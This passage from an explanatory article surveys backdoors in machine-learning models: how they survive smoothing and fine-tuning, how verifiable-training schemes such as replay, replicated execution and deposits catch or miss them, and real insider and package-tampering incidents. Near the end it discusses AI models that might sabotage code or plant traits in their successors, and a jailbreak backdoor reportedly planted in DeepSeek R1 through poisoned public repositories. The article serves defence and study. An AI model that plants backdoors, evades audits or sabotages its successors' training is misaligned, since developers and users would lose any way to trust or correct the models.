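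An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can plan for it by using a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues say that the signature backdoor would survive noise much smaller than the trigger if it used error-correcting codes, which keep a message readable when some of its bits change.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) raise a more serious objection in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Smoothing helps only if the model is right on most inputs near the one in question, and a malicious trainer can make it wrong on all of them. Suppose a tax authority buys a model that screens returns for fraud, and the trainer wants a particular person audited. The trainer makes the model flag that person's return and every similar one. The smoothed model still flags the person's return, and overall accuracy hardly changes because so few returns are affected.

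This is compatible with the earlier theorem, which shows that a smoothed model's answers change gradually and are accurate on average. The theorem does not guarantee a correct answer on an input the attacker chooses.

### Training the model further

The user could also try to disrupt the backdoor by training the model further on clean data. The 2022 paper shows that, at least in theory, a malicious trainer can completely prevent this further training from disrupting the backdoor. The trainer takes a network built from threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, puts three identical copies side by side, and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote.

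A small change to any one weight can affect only one copy, which the other two outvote, and small changes to the final unit don't alter the result either. The gradient is therefore zero for every loss function, so gradient descent changes nothing, however long the user trains.

The new network gives the same answers as the old one and is about three times as large. This proves that such a disguise is possible, but it would not be practical, because anyone who opened the file would see three identical copies, and a user would surely notice that fine-tuning had no effect. The argument also does not apply to most modern networks, because their units respond gradually.

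The signature backdoor can persist for a different reason, which is that a user without the private key has no training examples that activate the signature check. If the check's final unit outputs a constant zero on all other inputs, the gradients for the check's weights are zero too. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the secret-direction backdoor could survive further training.

Fine-tuning gives mixed results. Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoor in some combinations of architecture and dataset, but not reliably. Some backdoors in language models have survived it almost intact. Without a detector, the user has no way to tell whether fine-tuning worked.

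### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. They use a technique from the 1980s for getting correct answers from a faulty program.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. You can find 27 + 35 indirectly by picking a random number, say 60, and asking for 27 + 60, which is 87, and 35 − 60, which is 75. Then you ask for 87 + 75, which gives 62, the right answer. Each of the three questions has about a 15% chance of hitting an error, so all three answers are correct at least 55% of the time. If you repeat this with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly right.

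A backdoor is worse than random faults because the attacker chooses where the errors are. To find the correct output for an input $x$, the defence therefore queries the model only on inputs that, taken one at a time, look like random draws from the ordinary data. The model must be right on most such inputs, or the user would notice its poor accuracy. The inputs are related to one another, so the defender can combine the model's outputs to work out the correct output for $x$. For example, if the true rule is linear with no constant term and $a+b=x$, the correct output for $x$ is the sum of the correct outputs for $a$ and $b$. Making the model wrong at and near $x$ no longer helps the attacker.

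Smoothing also asks about many inputs, but they are all close to $x$, where the attacker may have corrupted every answer.

The paper describes two kinds of mitigation. Local mitigation corrects the answer to one input at a time, and works when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. Global mitigation produces a new model, and works for certain yes-or-no functions, including those that depend on only a few input bits and those that a short series of questions can decide. Both need only query access and make no assumption about the suspect model that the user can't check.

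The result is guaranteed to be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The defender must also do less work than learning the task from scratch would take, or there would be no point in using the suspect model.

All of this depends on knowing something about the true labels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no secure method of this kind can work for every distribution of data, much as Khaddaj and colleagues found that every defence against poisoned data needs an assumption about the data. A simple formula might describe some tax or lending decisions fairly well, but nobody knows of a low-degree polynomial that maps the pixels of a photograph to the name of a road sign, or a prompt to a good reply. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar methods might one day work on real models.

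Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) study the same problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, and prove that the defender can win in some cases but not in others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues list the main differences between the two approaches:

| | *Oblivious Defense* | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data distribution and the true labels? | Nature | The attacker |
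| Who chooses the input to be classified? | The attacker | Chance |
| Can the true labels contain noise? | Yes | No, they match a function from a known class exactly |
| What can the defender see? | Answers to queries | The whole model |
| Does the defender have correctly labelled examples? | In some constructions | No |
| What must the defender produce? | An accurate answer that is essentially the same with or without a backdoor | The true function's answer |

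A positive result in one setting therefore doesn't carry over to the other. The tax example fits the first setting better, because the trainer picks the person to target but has no control over which returns are really fraudulent. If the trainer also supplied the examples that defined fraud, the authority could no longer assume that the labels were honest, and the guarantees of *Oblivious Defense* would not apply.

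## Can the training run be verified instead?

If a customer can't settle the matter by examining the model, another option is to check how the trainer made it. Verifiable training methods let an outsider check that a model came from an agreed training run. The customer and trainer first agree on a training specification, which fully describes the data, code, settings, randomness and starting weights. Verification then aims to show that the delivered file $M$ is $A(D')$, the output of the robust algorithm.

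The obvious check is to repeat the whole training run from its specification and compare the results. That doubles the computation, and a customer who hired a trainer for lack of computing power can't do it. Even a customer who could would find the comparison difficult, because two runs that both follow the specification seldom produce exactly the same weights.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the representable numbers near 100 million are eight apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore changes nothing, and subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

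A gradient is a sum of many terms, and a graphics processor divides the work among many small units. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *OVIG* that different processors combine the terms in different orders, so their gradients differ slightly even when everyone is honest. The next step then starts from slightly different weights.

Software can make two machines produce the same result, for example by recording how the first machine rounded each number. Su and colleagues estimate that one such method needs 4.75 times as much extra computing as their own and over 1,100 times as much storage. Most methods therefore accept a repeated run, or replay, that comes close enough to the original. The tolerance must be loose enough for honest trainers to pass, but an attacker can hide a small change inside it if it is too loose.

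### The first training records

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the idea of a training record that others could check. It was mainly concerned with proving who had trained a model, and with catching unreliable workers when several machines train one together. The trainer regularly saves the weights, along with the settings and a note of which examples came between one checkpoint and the next. The verifier picks some of these intervals and repeats them. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid record as

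$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\,g(\theta_i,\hat x_i)\big)\le\epsilon$$

where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_{i+1}$ are successive checkpoints, $\hat x_i$ is the data between them, $g$ is the agreed training procedure, $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) adds that checking a record should cost less than producing it.

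The scheme is secure only if forging a record is hard, and attacks soon showed that it wasn't hard enough. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* describes how to replace examples in the record with others that produce almost the same updates. The data-order attack similarly uses genuine photographs to imitate the gradient of poisoned ones. A verifier therefore has to check both that the batches lead from one checkpoint to the next and that they follow an order agreed in advance.

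A 2022 follow-up paper was titled *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024), Chang, Jiang and colleagues reported that forged records could still pass a replay and that nobody had fixed the weakness. They also broke a newer scheme that examines only statistics of the checkpoints. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proof-of-learning that can withstand attackers as an open problem.

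Chang and colleagues propose a replacement, but it compares records from several people who claim to own the same model and picks the most convincing one. A customer worried about a backdoor usually has only one record, from one trainer, so there is nothing to compare.

### Repeating the work on several servers

A customer can also hire several cloud providers and compare their work. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025), the main server does the whole run in short stretches and returns the weights after each. For randomly chosen stretches, the customer also sends the same starting weights and instructions to the other servers.

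Honest servers should return models that behave alike. The customer measures the distance between every pair of models, finds the tightest cluster of distances and tests whether the main server's distances fit that cluster. The preferred measure, Zest, hides parts of some reference images and compares how the models' outputs change. The customer doesn't have to guess what the backdoor looks like, but must assume that enough servers are honest and that the dishonest ones don't collude and use different backdoors.

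Jia and colleagues tested 16 servers at a time. Half were malicious, and each of those used a different attack or trigger. Over 15 runs on image classifiers, the method correctly identified 239 of 240 servers (99.6%) as honest or malicious. The abstract describes this figure as the share of malicious servers caught, but the method caught all of them, and its one error was flagging an honest server as malicious.

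It also judged all five servers correctly in a test where they trained BERT, a language model, to sort news articles. However, Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues know of no suitable measure for models that generate text.

The standard test needs about six honest servers to be reliable. According to the paper, three servers can be enough if two are honest, but this requires the customer to send each job to every server five times and treat the results as 15 models. Copies from the same malicious server may share a backdoor, so this version gives up part of the no-collusion assumption.

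If an attacker needs only one step to plant a backdoor, the chance of detecting it is at most the share of the run that the customer repeats:

$$\Pr[\text{detection}]=\frac{mk}{T},\qquad \text{extra training steps}=mk(n-1)$$

Here the customer repeats $m$ stretches of $k$ steps each on $n$ servers, and $T$ is the length of the whole run. In one of the paper's examples, the run has 45 stretches of 2,000 steps, and repeating nine of them gives a 20% chance of detection. Not counting any repeated jobs, this adds 36,000 steps with three servers, or 40% of the original run, and three times the original run with 16 servers. Jia and colleagues note that a backdoor planted in one step may fade as training continues, so an attacker would often have to tamper more than once.

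The experiments also included attackers who knew about the method. A malicious server could fool a simple comparison of weights by training with a very low learning rate, but it could not fool Zest, even when it knew the reference images and trained its backdoored model to imitate a clean one on them.

### Repeating only the last layers

In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) propose Proof-of-Training-Steps, a check for language models that takes less compute. The auditor repeats a training step from the same starting weights and on the same batch, but updates only the last layer or the last few layers, then compares those layers with the trainer's.

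This works for a single step because the last layer's gradient depends only on the weights before the step, so it doesn't matter whether the earlier layers are then updated. After several steps, the trainer's earlier layers have changed and the auditor's haven't, so their results diverge even if the trainer is honest. In a test on Llama, detection got worse when the auditor checked more than one step at a time.

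The experiments covered the fine-tuning of four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The attacks made a model refuse harmless requests or answer dangerous ones when a trigger was present. For three of the models, checking the last layer alone revealed an attack when 10% of a batch was poisoned. For Llama, it revealed an attack only when 50% was poisoned. This is a serious gap, because the refusal attack on Llama already succeeded 56% of the time on average at 10%. Checking a few more layers revealed smaller attacks on Llama. The method also detected trainers who secretly added one to three poisoned steps before reporting their weights.

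An attacker who knows which layers the auditor compares might update those honestly and put the backdoor in earlier layers. The comparison wouldn't reveal this, and the experiments don't test this attack. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer. And the check doesn't suit LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune large models by training small added components, because LoRA leaves the compared layers unchanged.

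### Spot checks and deposits

OVIG, a system proposed by Su and colleagues, lets auditors use different hardware from the trainer. The customer publishes the training specification. The trainer trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals and posts a fingerprint of them on a blockchain to prevent later changes. Once the fingerprint is posted, a random draw decides which intervals a committee will repeat.

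For each chosen interval, the committee starts from the trainer's checkpoint at the start of the interval and replays the training steps to the next checkpoint. It then computes two gradients on the same batch, one from its own final weights and one from the trainer's. It checks the differences between the gradients from smallest to largest, because a single overall distance can miss a change concentrated in a few weights. The permitted differences are three times those found in honest runs on ten kinds of processor, to allow a safety margin.

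Su and colleagues tried four kinds of cheating on an image classifier, an image generator, BERT and a language model with four billion parameters. The trainer skipped part of a batch, reused an old gradient, used less precise arithmetic or altered the inputs. OVIG rejected every tampered interval that the committee checked. In most tests on honest runs, it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of intervals. The highest rate was 1.1%, when the limits came from a different dataset.

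They also designed an attacker who adds a small harmful gradient to each honest one and makes it as large as the check allows. The attacker tried to change a model's answer on 100 examples where its first and second choices were close. On the language model, the attack succeeded 86% of the time without a check and never under OVIG. It succeeded 64% of the time under replicated execution with seven servers, six of them honest. But that test used an adapted version of replicated execution, on a text generator that the original method doesn't cover.

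The same attack can get past the distance check in Proof-of-Learning. On the language model, it failed when the verifier compared the weights after every step, but succeeded 31% of the time when the checkpoints were 400 steps apart and 100% of the time when they were 2,000 steps apart. On the image classifier, it succeeded 60% of the time even when the verifier compared the weights after every step. In these tests the attack changed particular close decisions, so the results don't directly measure how well the checks stop an ordinary backdoor with a trigger.

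OVIG's reported overhead is 14.3% when a five-member committee checks 5% of a million-step run, or 25 of its 500 intervals. That figure excludes the work of setting the limits, and the trainer was updating only 25 million of the model's four billion parameters. The attack success rate of zero applies only to the intervals that the committee checks. A trainer that tampers with one interval has a 5% chance of being detected, and one that tampers with 20 has about a 65% chance.

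The trainer therefore has to put down a deposit and loses it if caught. If we leave out the trainer's fee and any savings on computing, the deposit $L$ must satisfy roughly

$$L>\frac{(1-p)\,V}{p-\eta}$$

where $V$ is what the attack is worth to the trainer, $p$ is the chance of detection and $\eta$ is the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest trainer. Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of $493 for their example. But if a backdoor is worth a million dollars to the trainer, $p$ is 0.05 and $\eta$ is 0.005, the deposit would have to exceed $21 million. Deposits are a sensible answer to a trainer who wants to save on electricity, but they may not deter a government or a criminal group that values the backdoor highly.

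### A recorder on the trainer's machine

In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer's own machine produces the evidence. A protected program runs alongside the training and writes a signed record of every step. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the step. To save time, the program fingerprints a small projection of the weights, chosen so that an attacker would have to change many weights to keep the fingerprint the same. The program also replays a random 1% of steps. A verifier can later check the record on one ordinary processor core.

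The tests covered language models with 100 million to two billion parameters. The system almost always detected inserted, removed or replaced training data when the attacker changed about as much data as published poisoning attacks need and spread the changes evenly through the run.

An attack that needs fewer dishonest steps is more likely to escape detection. If the only way to find a dishonest step is to replay it, replaying 1% of steps has a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 dishonest steps, but only about a 10% chance of catching one of ten. The augmentation attack based on AugMix planted its backdoor with ten batches. The verifier can replay a larger share of steps, but this makes training slower.

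All of this depends on the protected program, which runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour or extract its signing key. They call this an engineering assumption. Their formal proof allows for a stronger cryptographic link, but the fast version they measured doesn't use it.

### Proofs that don't need a replay

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data in it. They don't have to repeat the computation or trust the trainer's machine, but producing the proof is a lot of work for the trainer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single answer from a finished model, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before.

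*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only the small components that LoRA trains. Each step still took 16.8 seconds to prove, or 31.2 seconds with components twice as large. At 16.8 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours if the trainer proved them one at a time. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in less than a fifth of a second.

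An accepted proof in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) shows that the trainer's fixed weights give a stated value, such as a particular loss, on a given set of texts. A backdoored model can have an excellent loss on ordinary texts, so it could pass with a valid proof. To rule out tampering with the run, the proof must cover every training step. The survey describes ZkAudit, which proves that the weights came from training on a fixed dataset and lets auditors later ask further questions about the data without seeing it.

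Each of these methods replaces trust in the trainer with trust in something else:

| Method | What the customer must trust | Share of steps checked | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated execution | Several honest servers, and no collusion | The customer decides | $mk(n-1)$ training steps, plus the comparisons |
| Proof-of-Training-Steps | The auditor | Up to all, but only the last layers | At best, a third of the training time for each step checked |
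| OVIG | Most of the committee, honest limits and the deposit | 5% in the main cost example | 14.3% more computing |
| Training Witnesses | The protected program | 1% | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Zero-knowledge fine-tuning | The cryptography and the software that uses it | All | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step |

### Who supplies the random numbers?

Checking the code and the data isn't enough if the trainer can choose the random numbers, as in the secret-direction backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues give three remedies.

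The first and simplest option is for the verifier to supply the random numbers as part of the input. Some of the systems above already allow this. OVIG's published specification includes the random seeds, and the customer in replicated execution can choose the starting weights. This option works only if the numbers come from the customer and not from a file that the trainer provided.

Alternatively, the trainer can prove that the numbers came from the right random process. The proof has to cover how the trainer generated them, because a verifier can't detect the tampering from the numbers alone.

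The third remedy is for several servers to generate the numbers jointly, so that the result is random as long as one of them is honest. Suppose three servers each choose a number from 0 to 99 and lock in their choices before anyone reveals them. If the choices are 17, 58 and 91, the sum is 166, and its last two digits give the result, 66. Two dishonest servers can't steer the result, because they must lock in their choices before they see the third. The servers also need a rule for what happens if one of them refuses to reveal its choice after seeing the others.

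Each remedy has to accompany a check of the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving that the computation was done correctly takes the trainer considerably more work than doing it honestly.

### Signed checkpoints and trusted hardware

A signed checkpoint is a saved set of weights with a digital signature. A valid signature shows that the weights have not changed since someone with the signing key signed them, so checking it reveals whether an intruder has edited or replaced the file in storage. But the signature will also be valid if an attacker edits the weights before they are signed, or has the key and signs the altered weights.

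Signed checkpoints also commit the trainer to an account of the run, but only a replay or a proof shows that training led from one checkpoint to the next. OVIG links this account to the delivered model by checking that the first checkpoint matches the agreed starting weights and the last matches the final file. It also checks that parameters the trainer was not supposed to change are unchanged. Without such a link, a trainer could pass an audit of one run and deliver the result of another.

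Hardware attestation provides evidence of which program ran. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner and other software. The hardware signs a statement identifying the program inside. If that program records fingerprints of its inputs and outputs, the statement can connect a model to particular code and data. Attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof.

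The customer has to trust the manufacturer and the isolation. Su and colleagues cite recent research showing that weaknesses in the processor or the surrounding machine can still put AI programs in trusted hardware at risk. They call attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary". If an attacker got past the isolation and caused faults in memory, the signed statement would still name the right program. A replay on another machine could reveal the damage if it covered the affected steps.

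### What a verified run proves

Suppose the road-sign company writes a specification for the 250-model vote, with unaltered code and its own random seeds, and hires a trainer to carry it out. The trainer secretly uses the altered loss code that adds triggered copies of the photographs. When an auditor replays a step, the specified code computes a gradient from the stored photographs alone, and the result doesn't match the trainer's. The difference should be easy to see, since changing one token in a language model's input typically produced gradient differences about 700 times the permitted limit in Su and colleagues' tests.

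The trainer might alter only some of the models to avoid detection. But changing the 160-to-90 vote takes at least 35 or 36 corrupted models. If the auditor fully replays 25 randomly chosen models out of the 250, the chance of finding at least one corrupted model is about 98%. The vote and the audit therefore strengthen each other, because an attacker must corrupt many models to change the vote, which makes the tampering easier to find in a random audit.

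If the run passes a sound audit, the company has evidence that it received the models the robust algorithm produces, and it can again rely on the certificate of 34 changes. But the theorem assumes that training twice on the same photographs gives exactly the same model, and rounding differences could change a few votes. The company could fix the hardware and software as well as the seeds, or reserve some of the vote's margin for these differences.

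Suppose the company copies its architecture from a public website, and the architecture contains the checkerboard detector described earlier. The company writes the architecture into the specification, which an honest trainer follows exactly. Every auditor gets the same gradients, every server returns a similar model, and a zero-knowledge proof of the run is valid. The trigger still works because the detector is part of the agreed architecture. Jia and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoors in the architecture and software, and Su and colleagues define an honest run as one that follows the declared task.

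The altered loss code can produce either outcome. If it is only on the trainer's machine, a replay with honest code exposes it. If it is in a library that the specification names, the auditor's replay computes the same extra loss and finds no difference. In symbols, verification supports

$$M=T(D',P_{\text{spec}})$$

where $P_{\text{spec}}$ is the process in the specification. The promise of robust training applies only if $P_{\text{spec}}$ is also an honest version of the robust algorithm, and someone has to establish that by reading the code and the architecture. Privacy can make this harder. Training Witnesses can keep the training method secret, so a member of the public may learn that a run followed a particular program without being able to read it.

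Goldwasser and colleagues say that verified training deals only with a provider who supplies computing power. Many customers also pay for expertise and may ask the trainer to choose the architecture, write the code and set the training schedule. A dishonest trainer could then put a backdoor in the specification and pass every check by following it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case considerably harder and leave it to future work.

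## Which attackers remain uncovered in practice?

Researchers carried out almost every attack described so far, on models they had trained themselves. Real cases of tampering are fewer and cruder. In some, people disrupted training at their own company, and in others, strangers inserted harmful code into machine learning packages. There is no public evidence that any of them planted a backdoor, although some had enough access to try.

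### Trouble from the inside

In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. The company said the episode had not affected its commercial projects or its large language models (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*), and it called rumours of damage to a run on more than 8,000 processors exaggerated. It then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million (The Star, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*, 2024).

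Tian Keyu, the intern ByteDance fired, and his former colleagues still disagree about what he did (iFeng, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026). He admits that he stopped or froze another intern's programs about five times in ten days, and says he did it because that intern had been shutting down other people's work. His former colleagues say the interference went on for four months and disrupted two projects. A court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million, and the company has appealed.

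If the colleagues are right, this was an attack on the training process. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises their technical report, which alleges that he altered the code that divides the data among the machines, so that some examples appeared dozens of times and others never appeared. The report also alleges that he altered the optimiser, which updates the weights, so that some machines occasionally moved the weights in the direction that raises the loss. In an earlier project, training recovered only after the lead researcher stopped using the team's shared files and downloaded a fresh copy of a pretrained text model.

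Engineers spent more than two months looking for the fault. They suspected the network and the arithmetic before one of them found an altered PyTorch file on a training machine. All of this is one side's account, and by mid-October 2026 the former intern had not publicly responded to the new details.

Even the colleagues don't allege a backdoor. The changes they describe made training unstable and ruined saved checkpoints, so the team knew something was wrong and kept searching. If an attacker had planted a backdoor that didn't lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, the engineers would have had no reason to start searching.

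Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports a second case in China. In September 2024, a Beijing engineer logged in to a group of servers that his department had agreed to stop using. He deleted 89 terabytes belonging to another team, including training material and models the company had developed. The deletion ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it. Prosecutors said he wanted to free up space to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines. In March 2026, a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

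He destroyed files and hid nothing in a model, so the case is weak evidence about backdoors. But his old account still worked and let him delete another team's research, which shows that insiders can keep access long after they need it.

### Harmful packages

The attackers in two other cases were outsiders. PyTorch (2022) warned users who had installed its nightly version, a test release updated daily, on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022. The nightly version depended on a package called torchtriton. Someone had uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python software, and the installer picked that one. It ran a malicious program that collected information and files from the user's machine and sent them elsewhere (Wiz, 2022). The creator of the PyPI package denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

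SecurityWeek reports that the attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases. The maintainers renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI so that nobody else could use it for the same attack.

In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into several releases of Ultralytics, a popular package for training and running object detectors. They had compromised the automated process that built the first of these releases, so the harmful code was in the package people installed but not in the project's public source code. A reviewer who read only the source code would have missed it.

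Both packages ran on machines that people use to train models. Code running there can often read and change whatever the user can, which may include the loss function and the saved weights. These attackers took files and computing power. The incidents show that outsiders can reach the training process, but they aren't evidence that anyone has used this access to plant a trigger.

The best-known backdoor in a real model was planted through its training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories. Users could then bypass the model's safety rules. Pliny worked alone and, as far as their account shows, needed no access to DeepSeek's systems.

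There may be more process backdoors than this handful of cases, because people are much less likely to notice a backdoor that works as planned than a crashed training run, missing files or an overloaded processor. The DeepSeek case became public because Pliny helped to write about it. But there may not be many hidden cases either. Banerjee and Aarne think ordinary criminals have little reason to plant backdoors, because theft and ransomware pay better and take less skill.

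### Is poisoned data the main route?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoned data is the main way to compromise a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). They consider sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Backdoors are one kind of subversion.

A frontier company first trains a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker who publishes text there can't be sure that it will survive the company's filters or have the intended effect. The company then trains the model further on smaller datasets that shape its behaviour. Most of these are private, so an attacker usually needs inside help to reach them, but an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass.

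The amount of poison needed may also be small. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They then imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and a filter that removes 99.9% of the poison. If each document has 1,150 tokens, the attacker has to supply

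$$\frac{250\times 1{,}150}{1-0.999}=287.5\text{ million tokens}$$

That is about 0.0003% of the training text. If the filter caught only 99%, a tenth as much would do.

The calculation relies on two assumptions that favour the attacker. The first is that 250 documents are still enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than the largest one in the experiment, which nobody has shown. The second is that the filter is equally likely to miss each document, whereas a filter that recognises one copy of a repeated text may remove them all. However, a skilled attacker could do better than the calculated result. In a recent attack called Phantom Transfer, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

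The argument so far is persuasive, but its claim that other routes deserve less attention because they are fairly easy to detect is weaker. Banerjee and Aarne give two examples of these routes. An attacker might prune the model by setting some of its weights to zero, which leaves obvious zeros in the file. Or the attacker might add random noise to the weights, which makes the loss jump. Developers would see this because they routinely save checkpoints and record the loss on examples held back from training.

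Both examples crudely damage a finished set of weights, whereas the attacks on training code were designed to avoid such damage. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss code left an ImageNet model's clean accuracy unchanged, so a record of its performance would have looked normal. Every checkpoint saved after the code became active would also have come from the altered process.

Watching the training loss may not help a developer either. In the secret-stealing attack on fine-tuning, Li, Zhou and colleagues kept the hidden task's loss out of the loss that the training program reports. They acknowledge that the hidden task still changes the weights, which can gradually affect the reported loss, but the developer would not see the sudden jump that noise causes.

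Tampering with randomness resembles pruning even less, because the secret-direction backdoor leaves no zeros and doesn't raise the loss. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the backdoor undetectable only for a simple network, but their proof refutes any general claim that tampering outside the data leaves obvious marks.

Banerjee and Aarne's argument is stronger for direct edits to stored weights. A company that keeps an authentic copy of the weights can detect even a well-hidden edit, such as Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor, by comparing the two files. Good records make this kind of attack much less attractive, at least within the company that trained the model.

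They call attacks that introduce bugs or inefficiencies into training software "quite plausible" but outside the scope of their paper, and discuss them as a way to slow a rival's progress. They don't compare poisoned data with a malicious loss function that leaves performance intact, so their ranking doesn't show which is harder to find.

Ease of access is therefore a better reason for the ranking than ease of detection. A stranger can publish a web page more easily than they can change a well-guarded company's private code, so frontier developers are probably right to worry about scraped data first. The order may differ for a small company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own records. Strangers can't easily write to those records, but the company may have to run code from whoever published the model. Even a frontier company depends on public packages, and an attacker can tamper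 with those without entering the company's systems.

### Swapped models and hostile insiders

As one clear exception to their ranking, Banerjee and Aarne worry about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a backdoored model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. A swap makes the safeguards on training irrelevant, because the company's customers are no longer using the model it trained.

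Banerjee and Aarne's main remedy is to sign each checkpoint and compare fingerprints of the weights at every stage. After release, the company can regularly check that the model answering customers' requests has the approved fingerprint. This is harder during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making runs exactly repeatable so that others can audit them, but rounding differences make this difficult, as they do for all replay methods.

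They also consider saving the full state of the run after every step, but expect storage to be a serious obstacle. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes, not counting gradients or training data.

An insider can defeat many of these checks because the checks also depend on people. An employee who holds the signing key can sign a backdoored checkpoint, and one who writes the training specification can put a backdoor in it. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely and attacks by governments as more likely, though a government may recruit an insider. They think junior engineers are a risk because those engineers work directly with the data, code and weights. Executives may be harder to stop, since they can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business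 need.

The law offers some deterrence. Banerjee and Aarne expect severe penalties for employees who work for a foreign government, but as far as they know, nobody has tested whether the main American computer crime law covers someone who uses access the company gave them to subvert a model. The Beijing engineer's conviction does little to settle that question, since he used access he was supposed to have given up and destroyed data openly.

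Companies can require several people to approve a change to a dataset or the release of a model, and keep logs that no single employee can alter. These measures would force a dishonest engineer to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague, but they also slow everyone down. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work on data filters among separate teams so that no ordinary employee knows the whole system, but they acknowledge that this can make the filters worse and leave knowledge of the whole system to a few powerful people.

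### When AI systems write the training code

AI now writes much of the code at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its shared software in May 2026. This is the company's own measurement, and it covers merged code in general, so it doesn't show how much of the code that trains models came from Claude or how closely people read that code. But the figure is far above the 25% to 30% that Banerjee and Aarne cite for new code at large technology companies.

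Anthropic says on its Alignment Science Blog that existing Claude models help to develop later ones by writing research code, generating training data, monitoring other AI agents and assessing newly trained models. It names sabotage as a risk. In the worst case it describes, a model deliberately puts bugs in code or designs flawed experiments, which could make the next generation less safe. In its 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic judged the danger from one of its own models, which it has since replaced, to be very low but not negligible.

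Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, among the possible attackers. They think current models probably lack the ability to tamper successfully with a successor's training but may gain it soon. No public incident shows a model planting a backdoor this way. Models do have a documented opportunity to do so, because they write code that people use.

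Robust training, code review and replay have the same limits whether a person or a model wrote the code. But AI-written code is harder to review because there is so much of it and because related models may both write and review it. If one copy of Claude writes a change and another checks it, a single flaw in the model could affect both. The 250-model vote had a similar weakness when every training run used the same loss code. A reviewer from a different developer would help, although models from different companies may have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

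An attack on data can also become an attack on the process when an AI model writes the training code. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional case in which foreign agents poison a coding model's training data, and the finished model then writes vulnerable software for thousands of customers. If one of those customers uses the model to write training code, the poisoned data could lead to tampered code in the customer's training run, even if the customer's own data is clean.

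A compromised model could also affect its successor through the training data it writes. Banerjee and Aarne point to subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output even though the output looks unrelated to the trait. This happens only when both models come from the same base model, as is common when a company uses one version to help train the next. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model produced each synthetic example, so that developers can at least trace and remove the output of a model they later find to be compromised.

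### Who is covered, and who isn't

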